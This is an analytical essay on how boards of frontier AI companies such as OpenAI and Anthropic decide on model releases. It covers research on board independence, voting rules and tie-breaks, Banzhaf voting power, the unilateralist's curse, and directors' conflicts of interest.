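Researchers have studied board membership for decades, mostly by asking whether certain kinds of directors make companies more profitable. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black examined more than 900 large American companies in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002). They measured a board's independence as its share of independent directors minus its share of inside directors, and compared this with several measures of long-term performance. Companies with more independent boards did no better. Struggling companies tended to add independent directors, but they found no sign that this helped.

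Companies choose their own boards, which makes it hard to separate cause and effect in such data. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas partly avoided this problem in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010) by studying American rules introduced after the Enron scandal, which forced some companies to add outside directors while others already had enough. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily understand, judging by measures such as how many stock analysts followed them, and worsened where information was hard to get. Frontier AI companies almost certainly belong in the second group. The result suggests that adding outsiders without giving them expertise or staff could make a board worse.

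These studies measured profits and share prices, so they provide little evidence about severe harm to the public. A director who stops a dangerous launch may lower both profits and the share price. Severe accidents are also rare, which makes it hard to tell whether a board is preventing them. If five AI developers each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a severe accident, there would be about a 78% chance that none of them caused one in five years, and the careless companies would probably have earned more in the meantime.

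Banks are a closer comparison, since the financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested how they handled rare, very large losses. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored the strength of risk management at just over 70 large American bank holding companies. The score included the chief risk officer's rank and pay relative to the chief executive's, the experience of the board's risk committee, and how often the committee met. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had less exposure to extreme losses and fewer bad loans during it. The score doesn't isolate the committee's effect, and a bank's general caution might explain both its strong risk officer and its safer loans. But the study supports giving a committee time and a powerful member of staff to work with.

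David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries in *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (2012), and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns. They attributed this partly to these firms raising more new capital during the crisis, which protected lenders at existing stockholders' expense. If an AI board's job is to protect people outside the company, that result looks like a success. Expertise helps directors see risks but doesn't make them want to avoid them. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it.

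The nearest match to OpenAI's structure is in Denmark, where nonprofit foundations control many ordinary businesses. Earlier research had found these companies about as profitable as others, which surprised economists because nobody at a foundation gets rich from the profits. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen compared 113 such companies between 2003 and 2008. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate the foundation was from the company, including how much their boards overlapped. Companies performed better when the distance was greater. They suggest that foundation directors at a distance judge the business more objectively, much as an outside owner would.

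Their finding is only moderate evidence against an overlap of nine out of 11 directors, because it is a correlation and the outcome was again financial. A distant foundation has time to study annual accounts, but a director who wants to stop a launch may have days to act and needs to know what is happening inside the company. Separate directors with staff and good access to information might keep the benefit of distance while knowing more about the company.

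### Google's nine-day council

Members can also matter because of how others react to them. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her over her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. On April 4 Google dissolved the council, which had been due to meet four times that year.

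Google presumably wanted a range of political views on the council, which is a reasonable aim for a body that advises on technology used by everybody. But when the argument over its membership began, the council had no legal powers or record of useful work to protect it, and Google could end it with a short statement. A board of directors is much harder to abolish, but it can still lose its authority in practice if employees reject its members, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

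*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, draws on failures like this one. It discusses a body separate from the board of directors and organises the design around five questions: what the body is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it gets. Its responsibilities might include overseeing model releases, reviewing how the company manages risk, or hearing from whistleblowers. The body could be part of the company or a separate legal entity, which affects its independence and its access to information.

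The paper discusses options and trade-offs but does not test which designs work. Its most useful point about membership is that the choice of members depends on the body's powers and deadlines, and vice versa. A council that only gives advice can include people with widely different views, because their disagreements do little damage. A body that must decide within a week whether to approve a launch needs members who can read the test results and are available that week.

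## How does the voting rule change the result?

Two boards with the same members and opinions can reach opposite decisions if they require different numbers of votes. Suppose three of five directors want to release a model and two think it is too dangerous. The company releases the model if a simple majority decides, but withholds it if release requires four votes.

Directors tend to resolve disagreements privately and then vote unanimously, so close votes are rare. The voting rule still affects the private talks, because each side knows how many votes it would need. Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, so he would have kept his job if any one of them had changed sides.

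### Majorities, vetoes and quorums

Under a simple majority, a proposal passes if more than half the votes favour it. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, such as two thirds. Under a single-member veto, any one member's objection defeats the proposal. A company can also give a veto to one particular director, such as the one its investors elect.

A supermajority rule protects whatever happens when the vote fails. If a five-member board needs four votes to approve a release, two doubtful directors can stop it, but if the board needs four votes to halt a release, two confident directors can push it through. Anthropic's 2024 charter, which AI Lab Watch obtained from the state of Delaware, protected the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) by requiring very high majorities of stockholders to change it without the trust's consent.

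A percentage threshold also has to be rounded up to a whole number of directors. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required certain matters, listed in a private agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by investors with preferred stock. On a board of five, 61% means four votes, because three are only 60%. On a board of seven, it means five votes, because four are only 57%. Directors elected by the trust could therefore hold a majority of either board and still need one more vote on those matters. The September 2026 version no longer had this rule, but it had a milder one for issuing stock. A simple majority could approve an issue without the agreement of the investors' director, but for some kinds of issue this triggered terms that protect existing investors from dilution, which could make the issue more expensive.

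A quorum is the number of directors who must take part for a vote to be valid. In a Delaware company, a majority of all the seats is a quorum and a majority of the directors present decides, unless the company's own documents provide otherwise. On a board with seven seats, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can decide the matter. A higher quorum makes it harder for a few directors to decide alone, but easier for a few to block a decision by staying away.

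Under Delaware's usual rule, which requires a majority of the directors present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If six directors attend and three vote in favour, two vote against and one abstains, the proposal fails because three is not a majority of six. Under a rule that counts only the votes cast, it would pass by three to two.

Boards can also act by written consent, without meeting. In Delaware every director has to agree, on paper or electronically, so one director who refuses can force a meeting, though the majority can still outvote that director there. Before a hurried launch, this could give a worried director a few days and a chance to question the people who tested the model.

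### What happens when the board splits?

When directors can't agree, the default decides. The table shows a board of six on which a proposal needs a majority of those present.

| Rule for releases | Three for release, three against | Three for release, two against, one abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| The board must approve a release | No release | No release |
| A release goes ahead unless the board halts it | Release | Release |

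The votes are the same in both rows. A director who is unsure about a model and abstains helps block it under the first rule and release it under the second. The same is true of a director who misses the meeting, if the remaining votes are evenly divided.

The two rules give the same result when the number of directors is odd and all of them attend and vote. People drafting the documents can therefore easily overlook the default, and companies may discover its importance only after a director resigns or recuses themselves.

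If the default is no release, the board has to approve every update. Companies update their models often, so the board would either delay useful work or start approving updates without reading the papers. It would make more sense to require approval only for open-weight releases and for models above a stated level of danger, and to let the board halt any other release.

A tied motion normally fails, but a casting vote lets one person decide it. This prevents deadlock, which matters for budgets and appointments. But deadlock may be safer when the board is voting on a risky release, particularly if the person with the casting vote is also the executive who proposed the launch.

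### Five members and two kinds of mistake

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the number of objections needed to block a model. Five board members review each model. If a model is dangerous, each member has a 60% chance of noticing and objecting. If it is safe, each has a 10% chance of objecting by mistake. For now, the example assumes that members judge independently, so that for a given model, one member's objection doesn't make another's more or less likely.

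Let n be the number of members, p the chance that each one objects, and k the number of objections needed to block. The binomial formula gives the chance that the board blocks the model:

P(block) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. For a dangerous model and a rule of three objections, the sum has three terms, for exactly three, four and five objections:

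(10 × 0.6³ × 0.4²) + (5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The other results follow in the same way.

| Objections needed to block | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 33.7% | 0.05% |
| Three (simple majority) | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| Two | 91.3% | 8.1% |
| One (single-member veto) | 99.0% | 41.0% |

The best voting rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. Reducing the number of objections needed to block a release from three to two is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is at least about three times as bad as blocking a safe one, which seems easily true when the harm is severe. Reducing it from two to one is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 38 times as bad. The actual ratio could be far higher than 38 for a model that might help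 someone start an epidemic, but it is probably lower for one that might make fraud slightly easier.

If one model in ten is dangerous, almost four out of five of the models that a single-member veto blocks will be safe. Executives would soon notice that most objections were false alarms, and they might stop taking objections seriously or look for members who rarely object. Under the two-objection rule, a little under half of the blocked models would be safe.

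Larger boards make the veto still more restrictive. On a board of 11, the size of the OpenAI Foundation's in October 2026, a single-member veto with the same error rates would block 68.6% of safe models. A simple majority on that board would stop 75.3% of dangerous models, only slightly more than a majority on a board of five.

A veto also makes it clear whom to pressure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argued that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. A single director blocking a release needed to meet that target would probably find it harder to hold out than one of three directors who objected together.

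### If everyone relies on the same briefing

The example so far depends heavily on the members judging models independently. Suppose instead that all five read one briefing from management, have no other information and always reach the same conclusion. Together they object to 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Every voting rule then blocks models at those same rates, because there are always either five objections or none.

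Most real boards probably fall between these extremes. If the five members judge alike half the time and independently the other half, the two-objection rule stops 75.6% of dangerous models and 9.1% of safe ones. The choice of voting rule still matters, but much less than in the table.

Shared information also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose again that one model in ten is dangerous, and that all five members approve a model. If they judged independently, the chance that it is dangerous is about one in 520. If they all relied on the same briefing, the chance is about one in 21. An outsider who saw only the five-to-nil result couldn't tell whether the members had judged independently.

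In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for group decisions, which is that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter judges independently and is more likely than not to be right. Directors who read the same report don't judge independently, so adding more of them doesn't bring this benefit. Directors of AI companies are especially likely to share their information because they depend on tests that the company's own staff run and summarise.

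Four OpenAI directors voted to remove Sam Altman as CEO in 2023. Much of the evidence in Ilya Sutskever's memo against Altman came from Mira Murati, so to the extent that the directors relied on the memo, their four votes gave less assurance that the decision was right than four separate inquiries would have.

A board can reduce the overlap without changing its voting rule. One member could question the testers directly while another hears from an outside evaluator. Members could also write down their views of a model before discussing it, so that the first confident speaker doesn't influence everyone else. Discussion is still useful afterwards, because one director may have noticed a fault that the others missed, and a good argument should change votes. Directors also sometimes agree because they have all understood the evidence.

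### The empty seat at Anthropic

Anthropic's board before its stock market listing showed how a vacancy can shift power. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since May 2026, which left six directors on a board designed for seven, so a vote could split evenly. Under the charter that loops described on October 7, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties as long as he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

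The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power under a given voting rule. It is the share of all possible vote patterns among the other members in which that member's vote decides the outcome. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed it in the 1960s, after noticing that the votes of some local government members could never change a result.

On a board of six directors where the chief executive breaks ties, a proposal he supports needs only two votes from his five colleagues, because his own vote then makes a tie. A proposal he opposes needs four. His vote therefore decides the result whenever exactly two or three colleagues are in favour, which happens in 10 + 10 = 20 of the 32 ways the five can vote yes or no.

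Any other director has less power than the chief executive, deciding the result in only eight of the 32 ways the other five directors can vote. In four of these, the chief executive and exactly one other director vote yes. In the remaining four, the chief executive votes no and exactly three others vote yes.

| Board | Director | Patterns in which the vote decides | Share of total power |
|---|---|---|---|
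| Six directors, chief executive breaks ties | Chief executive | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | One third |
| Six directors, chief executive breaks ties | Each other director | 8 of 32 (25%) | About 13% |
| All seven seats filled | Each director | 20 of 64 (31.25%) | One seventh |

The last column gives the normalised index, which divides each director's figure by the sum of all directors' figures, so the shares add up to one. By this measure, filling the empty seat would cut the chief executive's power from one third to one seventh and slightly increase everyone else's.

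The empty seat meant that the trust's appointees could lose a vote they would have won with a full board. If the three remaining appointees opposed a release and the other three directors supported it, the chief executive's side would win the tie. A fourth appointee who agreed with the other three would have made the vote four to three against release. Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats, which have no vote.

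Leaving the board seat empty favoured the chief executive in any close vote, and loops urged the trustees to fill it. The trust may have had good reasons to wait, since the new director would help oversee one of the most valuable companies in the world.

If Anthropic used Delaware's usual quorum of a majority of all seats, four directors could have met and split two against two, and the chief executive would have prevailed with one ally. The trust's three appointees could also have prevented any vote by staying away, since the three remaining directors would have been too few for a quorum. This would have stopped the board from acting, but it wouldn't have stopped a launch that didn't need the board's approval.

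The Banzhaf index treats every vote pattern as equally likely, which is a weakness because real directors talk to each other and often agree. Two of the six, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are siblings and co-founders of the company. There is no public record of how they vote, but if they always voted alike, they would have lost on the six-member board only when all four other directors opposed them. On a full board, four of the other five could have outvoted them. The index also leaves out influence other than votes, such as the chief executive's knowledge of the models and his control over what directors see.

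It is unconfirmed whether the tie-breaking rule still applies. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' new Class F share immediately before completing its offering, and loops expected it to amend the charter again to do so. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed. The new charter may have kept, changed or dropped the rule. A Reuters report on the prospectus, published in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, covers the board's committees, its lead independent director and its later division into three groups. It doesn't mention a casting vote, but a news report could easily leave out such a detail. If the rule did survive, it would matter mainly when a seat is empty or a director is absent, abstains or has to withdraw, because seven voting directors can't tie.

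### The founders' vote within the stockholders' vote

Under the listed company's voting rule, ordinary stockholders also have much less power than their 49.9% of the votes suggests. The founders' Class F share outvotes them, so their Banzhaf index is zero as long as four of the seven founders agree. Protos quotes Anthropic's warning that buyers of Class A shares can't swing a vote "regardless of how they vote".

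If the founders deadlock, the other stockholders in effect decide, subject to a quorum, according to *Anthropic*, a Libnanews article on the final prospectus. Seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, but a tie could occur if one abstains or leaves.

Departures could also concentrate power among the remaining founders. Libnanews reports that the arrangement starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, and that the company takes back the share after another 450 days. If only three founders remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes, except on decisions that need a higher threshold. Stockholders don't vote on releasing models, but these votes elect three of the seven directors, who might vote on releases.

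### When many boards decide separately

A good voting rule inside one company doesn't control what other companies do. Suppose ten companies have each built a similar model that is too dangerous to publish, and a single publication would make such a model available to everyone. Each board judges independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish the weights. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 40.1%.

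Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Each person estimates, with some error, whether acting would do more good than harm. The person with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to act, even if the average estimate is that acting would do more harm than good. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

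The problem can arise even when no one is greedy or reckless. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The risk grows with the number of participants. To bring the overall risk in the example back down to 5%, each of the ten boards would have to cut its own chance of error from 5% to about 0.5%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They describe three ways to follow it. The group can share its evidence and decide together. If it can't, each person can consider that if they were the only one in favour, the others' reluctance would be evidence that acting is a mistake. Or each can defer to the group as a matter of moral duty, for example by acting only if most of the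 others would, even without being persuaded that the others are right.

Joint decisions would probably help AI companies most, but they are hard to arrange. Competitors may not want to show each other their test results, and an agreement to withhold products could cause trouble under competition law. An independent evaluator who sees several companies' models could pass on warnings without the companies negotiating.

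It is also hard for boards to learn from other boards' restraint. If nine developers have kept similar models private, a tenth can't be sure that they found a danger, because they may earn more by selling access. That was one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping GPT-3 private. Boards would learn more from one another if companies published their reasons for withholding a model.

The GPT-2 case suggests that acting alone isn't always wrong. In 2019, two researchers published their own version of the model while OpenAI was withholding the full one, which undermined OpenAI's caution, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI later reported no strong evidence of misuse, so the researchers may have judged the danger correctly.

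The same calculation can also be used to argue against excessive caution. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out that when any one member of a group can spoil a plan, good plans fail too often. If any one of five board members can veto a release, and each independently objects to 10% of safe models by mistake, the board blocks 41% of safe models. Requiring approval from several bodies has a similar effect. Anthropic's board and trust must both approve a Risk Report that relies on the danger already posed by competitors' models. If each independently refused 10% of the reports that deserved approval, 19% would fail. The company could ask again with better evidence, but patients or software defenders might wait months for a useful model.

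In the ten-company example, one board's decision to hold back keeps the model unpublished in 63.0% of cases, because the chance that at least one of the other nine publishes is 37.0%. A director's argument that restraint is pointless because somebody else will publish anyway becomes stronger as the number of developers grows, or if one of them publishes by policy. With 50 independent boards and the same 5% error rate, the chance that at least one of the other 49 publishes is about 92%.

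Shared information has a different effect across companies than inside a single board. If all ten boards relied on the same accurate tests and always judged alike, the chance of a wrongful publication would stay at 5%, because they would in effect be making a single judgement. But a fault in the shared tests would mislead every board at once, and all ten companies might then publish.

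## Do conflict-of-interest rules keep interested directors from voting?

Conflict-of-interest rules mostly don't keep interested directors from voting on releases. They mainly cover deals between a company and its own directors, such as a contract with a supplier that a director partly owns. A release usually isn't such a deal, so a director who stands to gain from a launch can normally vote on it. OpenAI once had a stricter rule, but it seems to have lapsed with the October 2025 restructuring.

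A director has a conflict of interest when something other than the corporation's good could reasonably affect their vote. The most obvious example is owning stock in the company. A director might also run a rival, which would gain from a delay, or a business built on the company's models, which would gain from an early release. A director with ties to a customer may favor early access and good prices, and one with ties to a supplier may favor large orders. Someone on two boards owes loyalty to both, and someone who also advises a government may learn things in one job that they can't use in the other. These ties don't imply bad conduct. Directors with no links to the AI industry would be easy to find, but most of them would know little about it.

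### What the law asks of an interested director

A director with an interest in a decision usually first discloses that interest to the board. The director may then recuse themselves, leaving the decision to colleagues who have nothing to gain from it.

Delaware rewrote its main rule on directors' conflicts of interest, section 144 of its corporation law, in March 2025, after several well-known companies had left the state or threatened to. The rule now blocks most legal challenges to a deal that benefits a director if any one of three conditions is met: disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith, knowing the important facts; disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed vote; or the deal is fair to the corporation and its stockholders. If most of the board has a conflict, the first condition requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors.

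Under Section 144, interested directors can attend the meeting, count towards the quorum and vote, but their votes don't help the deal qualify for protection under the first condition.

The 2025 changes also made it harder to prove that a director has a conflict. At a company listed on a stock exchange, courts must presume that a director is disinterested in a deal if the director isn't a party to it and the board has found that they meet the exchange's independence test. A plaintiff needs substantial and specific facts to overcome this presumption. Anthropic's directors have been able to rely on it since the company listed in November 2026.

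California is stricter with its nonprofits. If a director has a material financial interest in a transaction with the nonprofit, the board generally has to approve the transaction in advance without counting that director's vote. The deal must be fair and for the nonprofit's benefit, and the board must first have looked into whether it could get better terms elsewhere. In addition, at most 49% of directors may be people the nonprofit has paid in the past year for work other than serving on the board, or their close relatives. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so it isn't obvious how far these voting rules bind its directors. The voting rules also apply to the nonprofit's own transactions, while OpenAI Group launches the models.

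### Does owning the company's stock count?

Since 2020, Delaware law has provided that owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not, by itself, give a director a conflict of interest when the board balances profit against the public benefit. The reasoning comes from ordinary corporate law, which doesn't treat a benefit shared by all stockholders as a conflict. Stock is supposed to make directors care about the company's success. But when a board decides whether to accept a risk to the public in return for revenue, all stockholders have a financial interest in the revenue.

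Fan and Nguyen note that venture capital investors in ordinary start-ups typically insist on board seats to protect their money. The law doesn't disqualify these directors from decisions that would make the company more valuable.

Anthropic describes the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as "financially disinterested", but that description doesn't apply to the directors they elect. Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust chose and who sits on the board's safety and risk committee, holds 176,050 shares, according to Financial Express. They were worth about $19.6 million when the shares opened at $111.50 in November. Most of them apparently come from an investment of almost exactly $10 million by a company he owns with his wife. Financial Express also reported that from 2027, Anthropic will give each outside director $325,000 in stock a year, on top of $100,000 in cash.

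It's odd to choose trustees who have no stake and then let the directors they elect buy one, even if $20 million may not be enough to change the vote of a large drug company's chief executive. Paying those directors entirely in cash would be an easy improvement.

The same reasoning applies to the pre-listing rule, described by loops, under which Anthropic's chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict. If ordinary Delaware principles defined "conflict", Dario Amodei's large shareholding would not have stopped him from breaking a tie over a release.

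### The voting rule OpenAI adopted in 2019

When OpenAI created a for-profit partnership in March 2019, it allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in it. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the interests of the partnership's investors and the nonprofit's mission might conflict. OpenAI's example was decisions about payments to investors and employees.

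This rule treated a financial interest that a director shares with all the other investors as a conflict, which Delaware law does not. The rule's wording could easily cover a decision about a release. Suppose safety staff wanted three more months of testing, and the partnership could earn $500 million in that time by launching right away. The investors would want to launch, but the mission might require waiting, so directors with a stake would have had to abstain.

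But OpenAI didn't list releases among its examples or explain in its announcement who would decide whether a decision counted as a conflict. Presumably the board would. If directors with stakes could vote on that question, they could have declared that a launch served investors and the mission equally well, and then voted on the launch. If every launch had counted as a conflict, directors with a stake, including the company's chief scientist if he had one, could never have voted on a launch.

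OpenAI's rule covered only stakes in its own partnership, so a director with a stake in a competitor, a supplier or a major customer could vote. There is no public record of the board applying the rule to a release, and it could not have applied it to ChatGPT's because the directors heard about that launch afterwards.

The restructuring replaced the partnership with a company that has ordinary shares. The terms that Not For Private Gain lists from the restructuring agreements do not include the 2019 restriction. The closest replacement is the duty of OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters. Directors with a financial stake, who used to lose their vote, can now vote but must ignore that stake. The new duty has the advantage of covering every director, whatever their outside interests, but it is much harder for outsiders to check what directors considered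 than who voted.

### What the restructuring agreements say about independence

The agreements require a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. The company must also have a conflict-of-interest policy and three committees made up only of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. The board itself decides whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence.

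American companies normally let a board judge its own members, but they usually disclose more about the process than OpenAI does. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the three committees existed and no details of the conflict policy. It asked OpenAI to say which directors it counts as independent and by what standard. The policy may be excellent, and may even contain something like the 2019 restriction, but outsiders can't read it, and OpenAI would lose very little by publishing it.

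### Directors with AI businesses of their own

Reid Hoffman had many outside ties while he was an OpenAI director. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and was on both boards when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. His charitable foundation was among the first investors in OpenAI's partnership. He was also a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, which backed companies that used OpenAI's models, and in 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which built a competing chatbot. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid potential conflicts with Greylock's investments.

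Leaving was a reasonable solution, since by then he might have had to recuse himself from much of the board's business. But OpenAI did not fill his seat, which helped make Sam Altman's dismissal possible later that year.

Adam D'Angelo stayed on OpenAI's board after his company, Quora, launched Poe, an app that offers chatbots from several developers. Poe competed with ChatGPT but was also a customer of OpenAI and relied on its models. On November 6, 2023, OpenAI announced that users could build and share custom versions of ChatGPT, a feature similar to one Poe already had. Eleven days later D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, and some observers suspected that he was protecting Poe. No public evidence supports this. Three other directors voted the same way, and a collapse at OpenAI would have hurt Poe. But the suspicion damaged the board when it needed employees' trust, and D'Angelo could have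 avoided it only by leaving either the board or Quora.

Bret Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents, in 2023, the year he became OpenAI's chair. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* lists the relationship among its examples of self-dealing because Sierra is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". Taylor reportedly told OpenAI about his plans when he joined and said he would recuse himself where the two businesses overlapped. Recusal should work for a contract with Sierra, but it works less well for model releases, because a better OpenAI model could improve Sierra's product or compete with it, and Sierra would be only one of many companies affected. A chair also influences what the board discusses and when, even if he recuses himself from the vote.

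### Altman's investments

Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. He held none directly, but he had a small indirect interest through a fund run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. His larger conflicts come from his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, citing court filings from the Musk trial and press coverage of them, puts his stakes in about nine such companies at more than $2 billion. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, a fusion energy company that was discussing selling power to OpenAI.

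OpenAI followed the standard procedure in its May 2024 deal with the discussion site Reddit. It disclosed in the announcement that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, and said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it. When the Wall Street Journal examined Altman's investments the following month, Taylor defended him, saying he had consistently been open about them.

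*OpenAI Report Card* reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreements, and that Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all had personal stakes in Cerebras. The website calls this self-dealing, which is an accusation, not a court finding. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing and might well have signed the same contract if none of them had held a stake. The stakes alone don't show who negotiated the deal or who voted on it.

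Even if Altman and D'Angelo took no part in OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, they could still vote on the next model. If customers like that model, OpenAI will need more computing power and may buy some of it from Cerebras. A stake in a supplier gives a director some interest in launches generally, but conflict rules apply only when the supplier's contract comes up.

The dispute over the OpenAI Startup Fund was about disclosure. OpenAI announced the fund in 2021 to invest money from Microsoft and others in young AI companies, which would also get early access to new OpenAI systems. Altman legally controlled the fund until spring 2024, when OpenAI transferred control to one of its partners, Ian Hathaway. OpenAI said that the arrangement had always been temporary and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. Helen Toner complained that he had presented himself as an independent director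 with no financial interest in the company, but had not told the board he owned the fund. Both accounts could be true, since someone can control a fund without sharing its profits, but the board needed to know about his role to manage any conflict it created.

A stock market listing would force OpenAI to disclose more. US public companies generally have to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected closer scrutiny of Altman's portfolio as a result. Brockman has said that OpenAI will be ready to list in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for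 an IPO in 2027*, so these disclosures may not be public for some time.

### Microsoft's observer and two new customers

In November 2023, after Altman's return, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat on its board. An observer can attend meetings and read board papers. Microsoft was OpenAI's investor, computing supplier and customer, and it competed with OpenAI for business users, so it had several reasons to want to know what OpenAI would release and when. Conflict-of-interest rules that only restrict voting don't affect an observer. To limit what Microsoft learned, the board could only exclude the observer from part of a meeting or leave pages out of the observer's papers.

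Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership at the time, which probably made the decision easier.

David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who became directors in July 2026, do have votes. Not For Private Gain argues that they may have conflicts of interest because both banks are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

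A stock exchange would probably still count a customer's chief executive as an independent director. Under Nasdaq's test, a director who runs one of the company's customers stops being independent if the customer's payments exceed 5% of the company's revenue for the year or $200,000, whichever is more. If a company had $20 billion in annual revenue, a customer could pay it $1 billion and the customer's chief executive would still pass the test. The test makes sense for its original purpose, which is to find directors with a large business relationship to protect.

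The two banks probably have little at stake in any one release. A new model could give them better tools, but one that is good at hacking would also make them targets for criminals. Vince and Vélez should stay out of decisions about their own banks' contracts. But excluding them from every release vote would be hard to justify, because so many large companies use OpenAI's products that such a rule would leave few experienced executives able to serve.

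### Paul Christiano's two roles

Paul Christiano will recuse himself from OpenAI matters at the government testing centre he advises, not at OpenAI, which is the reverse of most of these recusals. This protects the government from an adviser who might favour his own company or pass on testers' findings before they were ready to share them.

It doesn't settle what he should do at OpenAI if the board discusses a rival whose unreleased model he has learned about at the centre. He would have to keep the information to himself, even if it suggested that OpenAI's own model was more dangerous than the other directors thought. He could still vote to delay its release, but he couldn't fully explain why.

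### Why did Jay Kreps leave Anthropic's board?

Jay Kreps, one of the trust's appointees, resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026. loops wrote that this was "presumably due to a conflict of interest", but that remains unconfirmed.

The timing gives it some support. Kreps was running the data company Confluent when Anthropic announced his appointment as a director in 2024. IBM agreed to buy Confluent in December 2025, and Kreps said he looked forward to building its future there (IBM, 2025). IBM completed the purchase in March 2026, according to the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch's *Confluentの基盤で精度の高いAI判断を支援、日本IBMがAI時代のリアルタイムデータ活用戦略を説明* (2026). IBM develops its own AI models, so Kreps might have ended up working for a competitor.

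Other facts make the explanation less certain. IBM named Anthropic among the companies Confluent already worked with, so he had a business tie to Anthropic before the sale and had stayed on the board despite it. He was also still on the board when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment in April, after the sale had closed. Anthropic did not explain his departure, so he may have left because of a conflict that took time to become clear, or because he had a demanding new job.

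### When a recusal changes the result

Recusal can reverse a decision even if no director changes their mind, for example when a board of seven has to approve a release and its directors favour it four to three.

| Who withdraws | For release | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 3 | Release |
| Two supporters who run customers | 2 | 3 | No release |
| Those two, and two opponents who own shares in a rival | 2 | 1 | Unclear |

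The last result is unclear because only three directors remain, fewer than the usual quorum of four. The board could count the withdrawn directors towards the quorum if they stayed in the room. But Delaware's usual rule requires a majority of those present to agree, so two votes would then be too few. A board can avoid this problem by assigning the decision in advance to a small committee of disinterested directors.

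Whoever decides which interests count as conflicts can therefore sometimes decide the outcome. If the chair's definition covers shares in a rival but not a customer relationship, the two opponents who hold such shares withdraw and the release passes by four votes to one.

Recusal can also remove the person who understands the subject best. Suppose a committee of five can halt a release by majority vote. Its only AI researcher has found a flaw in the safety tests and persuaded two colleagues, so the committee would vote three to two to halt. If the researcher has to withdraw just before the vote, the committee splits two to two and the release goes ahead. If she has to leave before the discussion, her colleagues may never hear about the flaw.

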